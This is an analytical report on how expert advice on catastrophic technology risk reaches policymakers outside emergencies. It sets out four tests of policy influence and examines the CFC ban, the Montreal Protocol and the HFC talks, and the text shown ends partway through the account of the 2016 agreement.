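# How expert advice on catastrophic technology risk reaches policymakers outside emergencies

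## What the channels are and how their influence can be judged

Expert advice on catastrophic technology risk is the information, warnings and proposals that scientists and other specialists give governments about technologies that could kill very large numbers of people or do lasting damage to the planet. Examples include ozone-destroying chemicals, fossil fuels, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI). Ministers seek out experts in an emergency, but at other times experts must compete with other government business for attention, often when few voters have noticed the danger.

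Experts reach policymakers through four main channels: formal advisory bodies, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), the media and direct lobbying. *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice* (Gottstein and Matz, 2007) describes a similar set, made up of bodies created by statute or decree, think tanks, experts whom politicians consult informally, and scientists who join the public debate uninvited.

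### The four channels

A formal advisory body is a committee or panel that a government or treaty has set up to give it expert advice. Some are statutory advisers, which are created by law and whose advice the government must request or answer. Others write scientific assessments, which are reviews commissioned for governments in which many experts state what they know and how certain they are. Members gain regular access to officials but give up some control over which questions they address. Gottstein and Matz observed that many such bodies have no authority to answer questions that nobody has asked them, which is a serious limit when politicians have not yet recognised the danger. Official status also does not protect members from attack. Patel (2026), in *Science Advice in Challenging Settings*, a review of 17 publications on advice in politically difficult conditions, describes three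 Swiss crises in which critics mostly attacked the advisers' independence, conflicting roles and closed procedures rather than the science.

Here, an NGO means a campaign group, think tank or institute outside government that seeks to change policy. Environmental NGOs are good at simplifying and amplifying academic research, according to *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018). Experts who work with an NGO may look less independent, so well-known scientific organisations often decline to join other people's campaigns. An NGO's access to policymakers can also depend on the government's goodwill. Patel reports that governments in Hungary and Poland favoured friendly think tanks with money and contacts, while critical ones lost both.

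A media figure is an expert or author who reaches policymakers mainly through the press, books, broadcasting or public statements. Experts can use this channel without an invitation, but doing so can damage their reputation for objectivity. James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist whom colleagues thought cautious, told the US Congress in June 1988 that global warming had begun, and told a reporter that it was "time to stop waffling so much". Grundmann recounts in *The role of expertise in governance processes* that a critic at the Cato Institute, a conservative think tank, then portrayed Hansen as the only scientist to link current temperatures to human activity.

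Direct lobbying means approaching officials or legislators, privately or formally, to win a particular decision. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which researches threats to human survival, has published a practical guide to it. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, advises researchers to write a short paper, keep a database of parliamentarians and their interests, adapt a standard letter to each, and concentrate on a few. For a meeting at the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, it recommends preparing a script and not improvising. This work takes time from research, and academic job applications usually have a section for peer-reviewed papers but none for policy work. The influence also depends on personal trust, and researchers who lose that trust can quickly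 lose their influence, even if their advice is good.

### Three jobs that advice can do

Experts can put a risk on the agenda, help design the measure that addresses it, or keep that measure in place afterwards. Success in one of these roles does not guarantee success in the next. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, separates agenda setting and adoption from implementation, and notes that many issues reach a government's agenda without becoming policy.

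Putting a risk on the policy agenda can take a generation. American scientists drew attention to global warming in the late 1950s, but for more than two decades it was discussed almost entirely within scientific committees. Sometimes a warning has no effect. At the start of the twentieth century, an international council of marine scientists warned that whalers were taking too many large whales. Andresen and colleagues report that the whaling nations ignored the warning and whaling grew.

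Designing a measure takes other skills. Someone has to decide what the rule covers, what it costs and who enforces it, and then find a version that politicians can pass. Signé gives the example of European Union water policy, where experts moved back and forth between the technical content of a proposal and its political feasibility. Maintaining a measure is slower and less visible work, which includes checking progress, updating the rules and objecting in public when a government lets them lapse. A standing committee is clearly better suited to this work than a newspaper article.

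### Why knowledge does not flow into policy by itself

Many scientists and officials have pictured the process using a simpler, linear model, in which researchers first establish the facts without regard to their use, others turn those facts into applied knowledge, and engineers or politicians act on it. If politicians fail to act, people who think this way look for a barrier, such as ignorance, missing data or a vested interest, and try to remove it.

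Scholars of science advice reject the model on several grounds, one of which is that facts and values cannot be neatly separated. An adviser on an uncertain danger must judge how much evidence is enough and who should bear the burden of proof, and measurement cannot settle either question. Sheila Jasanoff, whom Grundmann quotes, called such work "a hybrid activity" that mixes scientific reasoning with social and political judgement. Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist, in a chapter of *Influence* (2022), introduced by De Pryck and Hulme, object to the assumption that politicians must have knowledge before they can act. They argue that science and policy shape each other throughout.

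Past environmental treaties are a second reason to doubt that scientific agreement ensures effective policy. Few scientists dispute that biodiversity loss is severe, yet it has continued under an international convention meant to halt it. Andresen and colleagues studied six environmental agreements and found that strong political conflict tends to defeat a treaty even when scientists agree. They still consider scientific knowledge necessary, but not sufficient.

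Politicians may also have their own reasons for not following advice, and better science would remove few of them. Gottstein and Matz list several: the advice would lose votes, the opposition has already taken it up, nobody can follow the explanation, the experts have overlooked politically important side effects, or the advice arrived at the wrong time or reached the wrong person.

### Policy windows and focusing events

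The best-known alternative to the linear model concerns timing. The American political scientist John Kingdon proposed in 1984 that three streams run through politics more or less independently. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem; in the second, specialists work out solutions; the third consists of elections, public moods and interest-group pressure. A proposal can pass when the three meet, during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window, but most windows close unused. Attention seldom lasts long enough to develop a solution after a window opens, so, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out, experts may need to have one ready beforehand.

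A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws political attention to a problem and may open such a window. Birkland's *After Disaster* studies earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events. Their effects vary. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) contrast the Exxon Valdez oil spill with American school shootings. The spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, while school shootings draw attention but do not often change policy. They also conclude that Covid-19 does not fit the classic definition, because the pandemic spread over months and experts had expected something like it.

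A focusing event does not have to be an emergency. The comet that struck Jupiter in 1994 posed no danger to the Earth, but Joris, a student at Erasmus University Rotterdam who was collecting cases of policy on extreme risks, lists the collision among the causes of NASA's programme for tracking asteroids. Events like this give experts a chance to influence policy before anyone has been hurt.

### Epistemic communities and honest brokers

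Kingdon's theory does not explain why officials listen to one group of experts and not another. The political scientist Peter Haas offered an answer with his idea of an epistemic community. In the *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) defined this as a network of experts who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. These networks matter most under uncertainty, when officials who cannot tell where their country's interest lies turn to them for an explanation. Members who take posts in ministries and international secretariats can make the network's influence last. The best-known example is the group of scientists and officials behind the treaty to protect the ozone layer.

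Haas conceded that the distribution of power among states limits what such networks can achieve. One study in the same issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on matters well away from political conflict. The idea is famous, but the later evidence on it is thin. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most researchers had studied only groups of scientists and single cases.

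Experts with a shared policy aim have to decide how openly to pursue it. Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, distinguishes the issue advocate, who tries to narrow a government's choices, often to one, from the honest broker, who sets out the available choices and sometimes adds to them. His example of brokering is a travel website that shows every flight and recommends none. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the last chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) calls advocacy a noble role in a democracy but warns that it threatens to crowd out the other roles, above all the honest broker's. Scientists who lend their authority to a cause, even openly, risk letting politics overshadow the science. They often do it by stealth, pressing for a policy while claiming only to report the science. In a later online series with the same title, Pielke adds that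 brokering suits committees better than individuals, because a single expert has biases and rarely knows everything relevant.

Grundmann suspects that brokers mix facts with values as much as advocates do, and so doubts the distinction between them. Still, the distinction captures a practical choice. Patel cites a European Commission review which found that honest brokering can raise trust in advisers but lead fewer people to follow the advice, for instance on vaccination, than more directive methods do. Experts who believe a catastrophe is possible may find that trade-off hard to accept.

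### The four tests

Whether any of this produced a policy, and whether the policy held, is a question about particular cases. The same four tests apply to each case below:

1. No emergency from the risk was under way when the government acted.
2. The measure was binding or funded. A law, a treaty obligation or a budget counts; a speech or a strategy paper does not.
3. The measure outlasted a change of government, or officials were still carrying it out after about ten years.
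4. Documents or interviews trace the measure to expert advice.

A policy that passes the first test is a non-crisis action, and one that passes the second and third is a durable action. Ten years is a rough figure. DeLeo and colleagues cite the political scientist Paul Sabatier for the view that changes in policy often take a decade or more to become apparent. A measure from 2025 is less than ten years old, so it is too early to judge it on the third test unless a new government has already taken over and kept it. A change of government is a stricter test when the new government disliked the policy.

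A measure can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose that, before any outbreak, a country's science committee warns that criminals could order the DNA of a dangerous virus by post. Parliament funds an inspectorate and passes a law that requires suppliers to check their orders, with a list of controlled sequences copied from the committee's report. Four years later a new government dismisses the inspectors and stops enforcing the law. The measure passes the first, second and fourth tests but fails the third. Now suppose instead that the law survives for twelve years, but the cabinet papers, once released, show that ministers adopted it to secure a trade agreement and took the list from the other country. The committee's report appears only in the minister's speech. The policy is durable and the experts may have been right, but it fails the fourth test.

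### Problems of attribution

That fourth test is the hardest to apply because people who study influence usually begin with policies that exist, which tends to make experts look more influential than they are. Joris asked readers of an online forum for successful cases and planned to look for the conditions they had in common. One reader replied that the study also needed cases in which governments had rejected a proposal or never heard one. Joris agreed but had no room for them. Failed campaigns may also have had both a committed scientist and a friendly senator, so a study of successes alone can't show whether either one made the difference.

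Participants also write many of the accounts of how advice influenced policy. The Cambridge centre, in a statement for the national exercise that grades British university research, credited its own "research and lobbying activity" with leading governments and AI businesses to take measures against existential risk. The claim may be partly true, but the centre had a strong incentive to make it. Rios Rojas and colleagues based their six accounts of successful lobbying on interviews with six of the centre's own experts and one outside broker. They admit that credit is difficult to trace, and they advise researchers to ask what would have happened without them. The wider literature has a similar weakness, since much of it, according to Patel, consists of single cases and accounts given after the event.

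Channels usually act together. Hansen gave his 1988 climate warning in testimony to the US Senate, and newspapers reported it within a day or so. Senator Tim Wirth had arranged the hearing, and the United States was in a severe drought. No method can precisely separate the effects of the scientist, the press, the politician and the weather.

A citation doesn't show that advice changed a decision, because ministers can commission advice that suits them or quote a study to support something they have already decided. University guidance in Britain nevertheless counts a mention in a government report as evidence of impact. Advice can also have influence without being cited, since a conversation may change an official's mind and leave no record. The order of events doesn't prove much either. Each of the first five reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations'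 climate science body, came before or alongside some step in climate policy, but Kari De Pryck argues that people have claimed, rather than shown, that the reports caused those steps (discussed by Lidskog and Sundqvist in De Pryck and Hulme).

A dated draft that changes after a committee reports is stronger evidence of influence than a memoir, and so is testimony from an official who gains nothing by sharing the credit. Contributors to the special issue Haas introduced compared policymakers' beliefs in one country over time, and compared countries where an expert network was active with countries where it was not. Researchers can use experiments and statistical studies to make the same kinds of comparison among larger numbers of officials.

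## The ban on CFCs: from a 1974 warning to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and electronics. They are stable, non-toxic and cheap, and for decades nobody suspected they were harmful. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which began to remove CFCs from the world market. Many commentators treat the treaty as a model for acting on a scientific warning, but scholars still disagree about how much credit the scientists deserve.

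### The 1974 warning

In 1973 the chemists F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, at the University of California, Irvine, began to investigate what happens to CFCs after they escape into the air. Most gases react with something or wash out in the rain, but CFCs do neither. Rowland and Molina calculated that CFCs would last for 50 to 150 years and drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then set off a chain reaction that turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops, so its loss would affect the whole planet. In 1974 this was a hypothesis, and nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

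Molina and Rowland published their paper in *Nature* in June 1974. It passed "almost unnoticed", Rowland (1987) recalled, until the American Chemical Society organised a press conference around its September meeting. Within weeks the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, convened a panel of five, including Rowland, to judge how urgent the problem was. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, write instead that Molina and Rowland held a press conference with the help of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and called for a boycott and a ban on CFC sprays. Rowland's account is first-hand and much earlier, though there may have been more than one press conference. NRDC was certainly active by November, when it asked the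 Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban the sprays at once (*Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975).

Rowland spent years giving lectures, interviews and testimony. The best evidence that this mattered comes from James Lovelock, the British scientist who first measured CFCs in the air and who opposed early regulation. Lovelock told Grundmann in 1995 that Rowland had been "missionary" about the subject and had taken his speech to every little town. Lovelock disliked the method but thought that without it the public and politicians would probably never have taken the issue seriously. Rowland's campaigning damaged his reputation among his colleagues, many of whom regarded him as an extremist until the early 1980s.

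### The American aerosol ban

Spray cans accounted for about half of the world's CFC use in 1974, and they were the easiest use to give up because roll-on deodorants, pump sprays and cans filled with butane already existed. Oregon banned CFC sprays in June 1975, and the same month Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American aerosol manufacturer, announced it would stop using CFCs. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the dispute, records that the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected NRDC's request in July for lack of evidence. According to Andersen and colleagues, firms that had switched advertised against CFCs so successfully that almost every American company had stopped using them in sprays before the national ban.

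The CFC industry disputed the warning. DuPont, the largest producer, bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* on 30 June 1975, promising to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed a danger to health. It then spent years arguing that no such evidence existed. A trade magazine, *Aerosol Age*, suggested that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents.

In a September 1976 report, the National Academy confirmed the hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation. A month later the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a phase-out, accepting the Academy's science but not its advice on timing. Alexander Schmidt, who headed the FDA, called it a case of "negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk" (quoted in Morris, 2021, *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary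 Principle*).

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let the EPA regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere", without having to prove harm. On 17 March 1978, according to EBSCO, three federal agencies announced a joint ban on non-essential CFC sprays, and the ban began on 15 October. Histories date the ban anywhere from 1976 to 1978, probably because it came in stages.

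### Stalemate and the Vienna Convention

The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners, foams or solvents, and CFC use in them kept growing. In 1980, under Jimmy Carter, the EPA formally found that CFCs still posed a danger. Ronald Reagan, who strongly opposed environmental regulation, took office in 1981. The science also became less certain for a while. In 1982 a new National Academy report suggested that the threat was smaller than scientists had thought, and some members of Congress used it to argue against further controls. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* adds that the press had largely lost interest between 1977 and 1985.

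Two less visible efforts kept CFCs on the policy agenda. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), under its director Mostafa Tolba, had set up a committee in 1977 to develop the scientific basis for international action. In NRDC's *Happy Birthday to the Ozone Layer*, NRDC lawyer David Doniger describes suing the EPA in 1984, arguing that the agency's own 1980 finding obliged it to restrict the remaining uses. The case ended in a settlement that required the EPA to decide whether to regulate CFCs, and in an interview, NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, Doniger credits it with creating leverage for a treaty. That is a participant's claim, but the legal mechanism is clear enough, since American producers now faced possible new rules at home that their foreign competitors would escape.

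In March 1985, 34 countries agreed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring and to share information, and it provided a framework for a later protocol. It set no limits on CFCs, which it named only in an annex, as one of many substances that might affect the ozone layer.

### The ozone hole and the international assessment

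In May 1985, two months after Vienna, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay in Antarctica showing that early-spring ozone levels there had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. Experts had expected a loss of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent over a century, and no model had predicted such a large drop. Japanese scientists had published similar readings the year before without recognising their importance. American and Japanese satellites had missed the drop because programmers had set the computers to reject such low readings as errors.

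Farman blamed CFCs at once, in news conferences and interviews, but other scientists thought natural causes were possible. Eighteen researchers went to Antarctica in August 1986 to look for the explanation. They concluded that chlorine chemistry "probably plays an important role".

A large scientific assessment was already under way. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist, had noticed in the early 1980s that six bodies, including the European Community (EC), the British government and NASA itself, had each commissioned a report on ozone. He told Grundmann that industry focused on the differences between the reports rather than what they had in common. So Watson persuaded the scientists to write a single report. About 150 of them from various countries worked for more than a year and produced *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which ran to nearly 1,100 pages in three volumes. UNEP, the World Meteorological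 Organization, the European Commission and the German research ministry all took part, which made it hard for European governments to dismiss the result as American. The assessment gave the negotiators a common set of data to argue from, though it did not settle how much ozone the world would lose.

### DuPont, Washington and the treaty

American industry changed its position before the formal talks began. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs, accepted the idea of international controls. DuPont also declared its support that year. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that the company "single-handedly destroyed" the united corporate front. But DuPont supported only a cap on future growth in emissions, far short of a ban. *Du Pont*, a critical case study from Greenpeace, quotes a March 1988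 letter to US senators in which the company's chairman denied, six months after the treaty, that the evidence justified "dramatic" reductions.

The State Department set out its principles for a treaty on 3 November 1986, and negotiations opened the following month. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, faced opposition from Japan, the Soviet Union and above all the EC, which relied heavily on data from the chemical companies ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in Germany. In his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) recalled that company executives often sat on official delegations and that his team once found an EC instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Britain opposed controls so firmly, he said, that in 1985 it stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had found the ozone hole. American chemical manufacturers paid instead,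 because they wanted the uncertainty resolved one way or the other.

American advocates of a treaty also lobbied abroad. *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann, 2002) describes how the US government argued for the treaty through its embassies and sent scientists to foreign capitals. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) worked with previously fairly passive environmental groups in Europe and Japan. Its efforts in Britain led to television interviews, press articles and questions in Parliament, and in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain the campaigners.

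A fight inside the Reagan administration nearly undid the American position. Officials from the Interior Department, the Office of the US Trade Representative and the White House budget office tried to weaken it in 1987, and opponents of controls argued that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed that argument when it became public. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that George Shultz, the secretary of state, was especially important in blocking the efforts to weaken the position. Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA against other members of his Cabinet. American industry stayed out of the dispute.

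In February 1987 Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the talks, thought a cut of 10 to 20 per cent over the next decade was the most governments could achieve. The treaty of 16 September 1987 required them to cut CFC production and imports to half of 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, in 1992.

Some of the movement in those seven months came from the bargaining itself. Parson (1997), in *International Environmental Negotiations*, reviews a history of the talks by Szell, who noticed that supporters of controls could open with extreme demands and still gain a good deal when they retreated, while their opponents could not ask for anything weaker than the status quo. Committee rules in Brussels also helped. Membership of the small group that drafted the EC's position rotated, and stricter controls became easier to support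 once Britain's turn ended.

### Whether the ozone hole made it a crisis

Benedick insists that the treaty was "preventive action on a global scale". He points out that, at the time of the talks, thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing emission levels. Ultraviolet radiation at ground level seemed, if anything, to have fallen. Most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes.

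Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, replies that the hole focused policymakers' attention, all the more because nobody had expected it. The hole was not officially a topic in Montreal, but he argues that it influenced the negotiations. It also changed how people pictured the danger, from a layer slowly thinning to one with a hole in it. Rowland told the *New York Times* in December 1986 that the loss over Antarctica had turned a computer hypothesis into "a current reality".

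The dates partly support each of them. The American aerosol ban, NRDC's lawsuit, the start of the international assessment and the Vienna Convention came before the ozone hole became public knowledge. DuPont's change of mind, the American negotiating principles and every binding international limit came after. In March 1985 governments could not agree on any limits, and thirty months later they agreed to halve production. The hole was probably one reason for the change, but the assessment and the threat of new American rules fall in the same period, so nobody can separate their effects by date alone.

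The content of the treaty supports Benedick's view. Halving production was a plausible first step against slow depletion but a poor answer to an emergency over Antarctica, because gases that last for a century would still build up in the atmosphere. Proof that CFCs caused the hole came only after the signing. The first results of a second Antarctic expedition appeared about two weeks later, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. Governments agreed to a complete phase-out in 1990, once they had that evidence.

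Benedick has an interest in presenting his treaty as foresight, and delegates could still think about the ozone hole despite an official rule against discussing it. The political scientist Karen Litfin concluded that the hole made some readings of the uncertain science more acceptable than others, even though negotiators said they were leaving the hole aside. It seems to have affected officials, executives and journalists more than the general public. In an American poll from around the end of 1987, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems. The hole was therefore a focusing event, but it had not created an emergency for any of the negotiating governments.

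### Epistemic community or commercial interest

The best-known explanation of the treaty comes from *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992), which draws on more than 35 interviews and on UNEP and State Department files. Haas argues that a transnational epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Its members sometimes persuaded individuals and sometimes took control of the channels through which decisions passed. Their greatest success was influencing the United States, the most powerful government, and DuPont, the largest producer. Once these two had acted, other countries and companies faced different choices, whether or not the science had convinced them.

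Litfin set out to apply this theory in her book *Ozone Discourses* and found that her evidence did not fit it. As Parson summarises her reasons, the scientists did not fully agree, what they did know could not dictate a policy, and any forecast of damage also depended on assumptions about economic growth. Haas reports in his own notes that projected harm to public health was 90 per cent greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than if they grew by 1.2 per cent. In 1986 American advocates of controls drew attention to this long-term growth, which made the same atmospheric science look much more alarming. Litfin gives much of the credit to "knowledge brokers", technically skilled officials in the lower ranks of ministries who interpreted the science for their superiors and shaped it to suit political ends.

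Grundmann goes further and argues that, strictly speaking, no epistemic community existed before the joint assessments. There were a few outspoken scientists, whose credibility rose when events seemed to prove them right, and their allies in NGOs and the press. He thinks the public concern they created did more than the assessment reports, which governments used mainly to justify controls. Litfin's brokers, however, look much like the "concerned policymakers" in Haas's network. All three scholars agree that a fairly small group of committed experts and officials mattered, but they disagree about whether its power came from shared scientific belief. The critics have the stronger case on that point, since governments signed the Protocol before scientists could explain the ozone hole. Parson also criticizes Litfin's method because it does not allow her to test rival explanations.

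Commercial interest is one such rival explanation. DuPont had identified HFC-134a as a leading substitute for CFCs in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. It spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the programme in 1986, before the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers a new and better market. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, DuPont's executives also came to see that limits on supply would raise prices. American producers had a further motive, because they complained that the aerosol ban had given their European rivals an advantage, and a treaty would bind those rivals too.

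Profit alone does not explain when DuPont changed sides. The patent was six years old by then, and the company had stopped its research in the meantime because no one was forcing customers to switch. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves also cite the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation, and scientists and NGOs played some part in both. The substitutes were not ready either, and in 1987 a team of experts working for the EPA estimated that they would cost three to five times as much as CFCs. Litfin called it "a chicken-and-egg situation", in which substitutes depended on regulation, which in turn depended on the promise of substitutes. The aerosol ban had avoided this problem because aerosols were the one use for which alternatives were already cheap.

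It also helped that five companies in four countries dominated world CFC production. Experts had few firms to persuade, and other producers tended to follow DuPont. This is one reason Grundmann warns against treating the ozone case as a lesson for climate policy.

### The ozone measures under the four tests

The aerosol ban easily passes the first test, because regulators acted on models alone, years before anyone had reported damage. The Montreal Protocol passes less clearly, because although no emergency was under way, the talks followed an alarming discovery.

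In August 1988 the EPA issued rules to halve American production and imports of CFCs through tradable allowances, according to its *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*. Congress added a tax on CFCs in 1989. Both measures were binding, whereas the Vienna Convention, though a treaty, did not require anyone to produce less.

The aerosol ban and the Protocol also lasted. The ban survived the change from Carter to Reagan, even though Reagan disliked regulation. Governments repeatedly strengthened the Protocol with the help of its permanent expert panels. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it, and by 2017, according to Andersen and colleagues, the world had phased out 99 per cent of the substances it controlled.

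On the fourth test, the path from advice to policy is clearest for the aerosol ban. It runs from the 1974 paper through NRDC's petition and the Academy's report to the rules the agencies proposed a month later. For the Protocol, the EPA's 1980 finding, the lawsuit based on it and the declassified Cabinet papers are a good written record, but much of the other evidence comes from participants, including Benedick, Doniger and Andersen. Experts put CFCs on the agenda and told governments which chemicals to restrict. The 50 per cent figure is harder to trace to their advice, because negotiators reached it by bargaining and no scientific finding pointed to it.

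## The ozone treaty's expert panels and the 2016 agreement on HFCs

The Montreal Protocol obliges governments to review its limits on ozone-destroying chemicals at least every four years, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Mostafa Tolba of UNEP set up permanent expert panels in 1988 to provide this information, and the treaty's members, known as parties, have relied on them ever since. In 2016 the parties also agreed to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which manufacturers had adopted to replace CFCs. HFCs do almost no harm to ozone but warm the climate strongly.

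### How the panels work

Tolba began with four panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The last two later merged, so there are now three. Every four years the panels combine their main findings in one report, according to *Assessment Panels* by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

The original rules, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, called for panels of internationally recognised experts from as many parts of the world as possible. Each panel had to finish its report ten months before governments met to review the limits. A working group of the parties then combined the reports and drafted recommendations, which went to every government at least eight months before the meeting. Officials therefore had time to consult their ministries and industries before they negotiated.

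The technology panel works out which uses of a chemical can stop, how soon and at what cost. Its technical options committees cover particular uses, such as refrigeration and foams. Engineers at companies that made or used the chemicals had much of the necessary knowledge, so Tolba admitted experts from industry and the armed forces. CFC producers could sit on the committees but not on the main panel. Stephen Andersen and colleagues write that Tolba favoured people from organisations that had promised to give up ozone-destroying substances, and that the panels published their findings without political censorship. Andersen co-chaired the technology panel for many years, so this is an insiders' account.

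Parties put specific questions to the panels in formal decisions. Panel members also attend the talks, and in 2025 they supported delegates who were negotiating draft decisions, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. The parties can speed up the timetable for a chemical already on the treaty's list by adopting an adjustment, which takes effect automatically. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Between 1990 and 2016 the parties adopted five amendments and made adjustments at six meetings. Adjustments make technical advice unusually powerful, because a finding that a substitute works can lead to a binding deadline without another vote in any parliament.

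The technology panel may have influenced the limits more than the science panel did. Atmospheric scientists could tell a government that a chemical was dangerous, but if manufacturers objected, the government also needed to know whether they could manage without it. The committee on halons, for example, could not at first agree to end production and proposed a 60 per cent cut. But only a small fraction of the halon people bought was ever used on real fires. Rich countries were able to stop production by the end of 1993, before chemical substitutes were fully on the market, by reducing needless discharges and managing existing stocks better. Scientists could not have learned that this was possible by measuring the ozone layer. Still, the technology panel had no reason to look for substitutes until scientists had identified a chemical as harmful.

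### The Velders papers and the island states' proposal

Some early substitutes for CFCs were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also destroy ozone, though less than CFCs do. HFCs contain no chlorine, and from about 1995 manufacturers used more and more of them in refrigerators and air conditioners.

In 2007 Guus Velders, a Dutch atmospheric physicist, published a paper with American colleagues on what the ozone treaty had done for the climate. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, so phasing them out had slowed global warming. Birmpili (2018), in *Montreal Protocol at 30*, puts the treaty's contribution in 2010 at about five times the yearly target of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force. Later in 2007 the ozone treaty's parties agreed to phase out HCFCs sooner, and Andersen and colleagues say the Velders paper motivated the decision.

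A faster end to HCFCs would increase demand for HFCs. In 2009 the same team published a second paper, which projected future HFC emissions. Visschedijk, in *Even Trump cannot stop the climate policy*, quotes Velders as saying that by 2050 HFCs would contribute 10 to 20 per cent to global warming. Much of the growth would come from developing countries, where more people were buying air conditioners and refrigerators.

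Andersen and colleagues credit this second paper with motivating the 2016 agreement. But Stephen Andersen co-wrote both papers, as did Mack McFarland, a scientist at DuPont. The timing also complicates the claim, because Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the treaty in spring 2009, in time for that November's meeting, and the paper did not appear until June. The two countries may, however, have known the results before publication.

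They proposed using an ozone treaty to control HFCs, which do not deplete ozone. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), the legal justification was that the parent Vienna Convention also covers changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. The practical argument was that substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs, and that the Montreal Protocol already had a tested way of limiting the production and consumption of such chemicals, whereas the climate treaties dealt with emissions.

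### IGSD's campaign and industry's position

The Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development (IGSD), an NGO in Washington, campaigned for the amendment. Its president, Durwood Zaelke, argued that governments had to cut short-lived pollutants such as HFCs as well as carbon dioxide. Scientific papers were central to the institute's case. IGSD's *Setting the Stage for Climate Action Under the Montreal Protocol* describes 12 of them, by about 40 scientists from 10 countries. It says that negotiators read the papers directly and that the papers persuaded sceptics.

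Many accounts of IGSD's influence come from IGSD. Andersen and colleagues has four authors, two of whom work there, and IGSD's *Montreal Protocol’s Kigali Amendment 10th Anniversary* (2026) offered journalists the institute's experts as commentators for the agreement's tenth anniversary. The interviewer in IISD's *Durwood Zaelke Talks HFCs, Kigali and Multilateralism* called Zaelke "highly instrumental" and asked what role IGSD had played. Zaelke mostly described progress and setbacks in the talks, then praised American and Rwandan officials, the island states and the African group. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's detailed *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016) on the final meeting does not mention the institute, although a record of formal sessions would miss most lobbying. IGSD probably helped to keep delegates aware of the science, but none of these accounts shows that it changed a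 particular government's position.

Industry was less hostile to limits on HFCs than it had been to the first controls on CFCs. Honeywell and Chemours, the company that took over DuPont's refrigerants, had developed hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which have little effect on the climate, and stood to sell more HFOs if governments restricted HFCs. Velders also thought alternatives could be profitable. Manufacturers in developing countries had more reason to worry, because they would have to convert their factories and might have to pay for foreign patents.

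### Seven years of talks

For several years the parties could not agree to set up a negotiating group. The United States, Canada and Mexico made a joint proposal in 2010, but meetings in 2012 and 2013 ended without agreement on HFCs. Velders dates the turning point to a G20 summit in 2013, where Barack Obama persuaded China and India to support a phase-down. If that is right, Obama's diplomacy contributed more to the turning point than any expert panel did.

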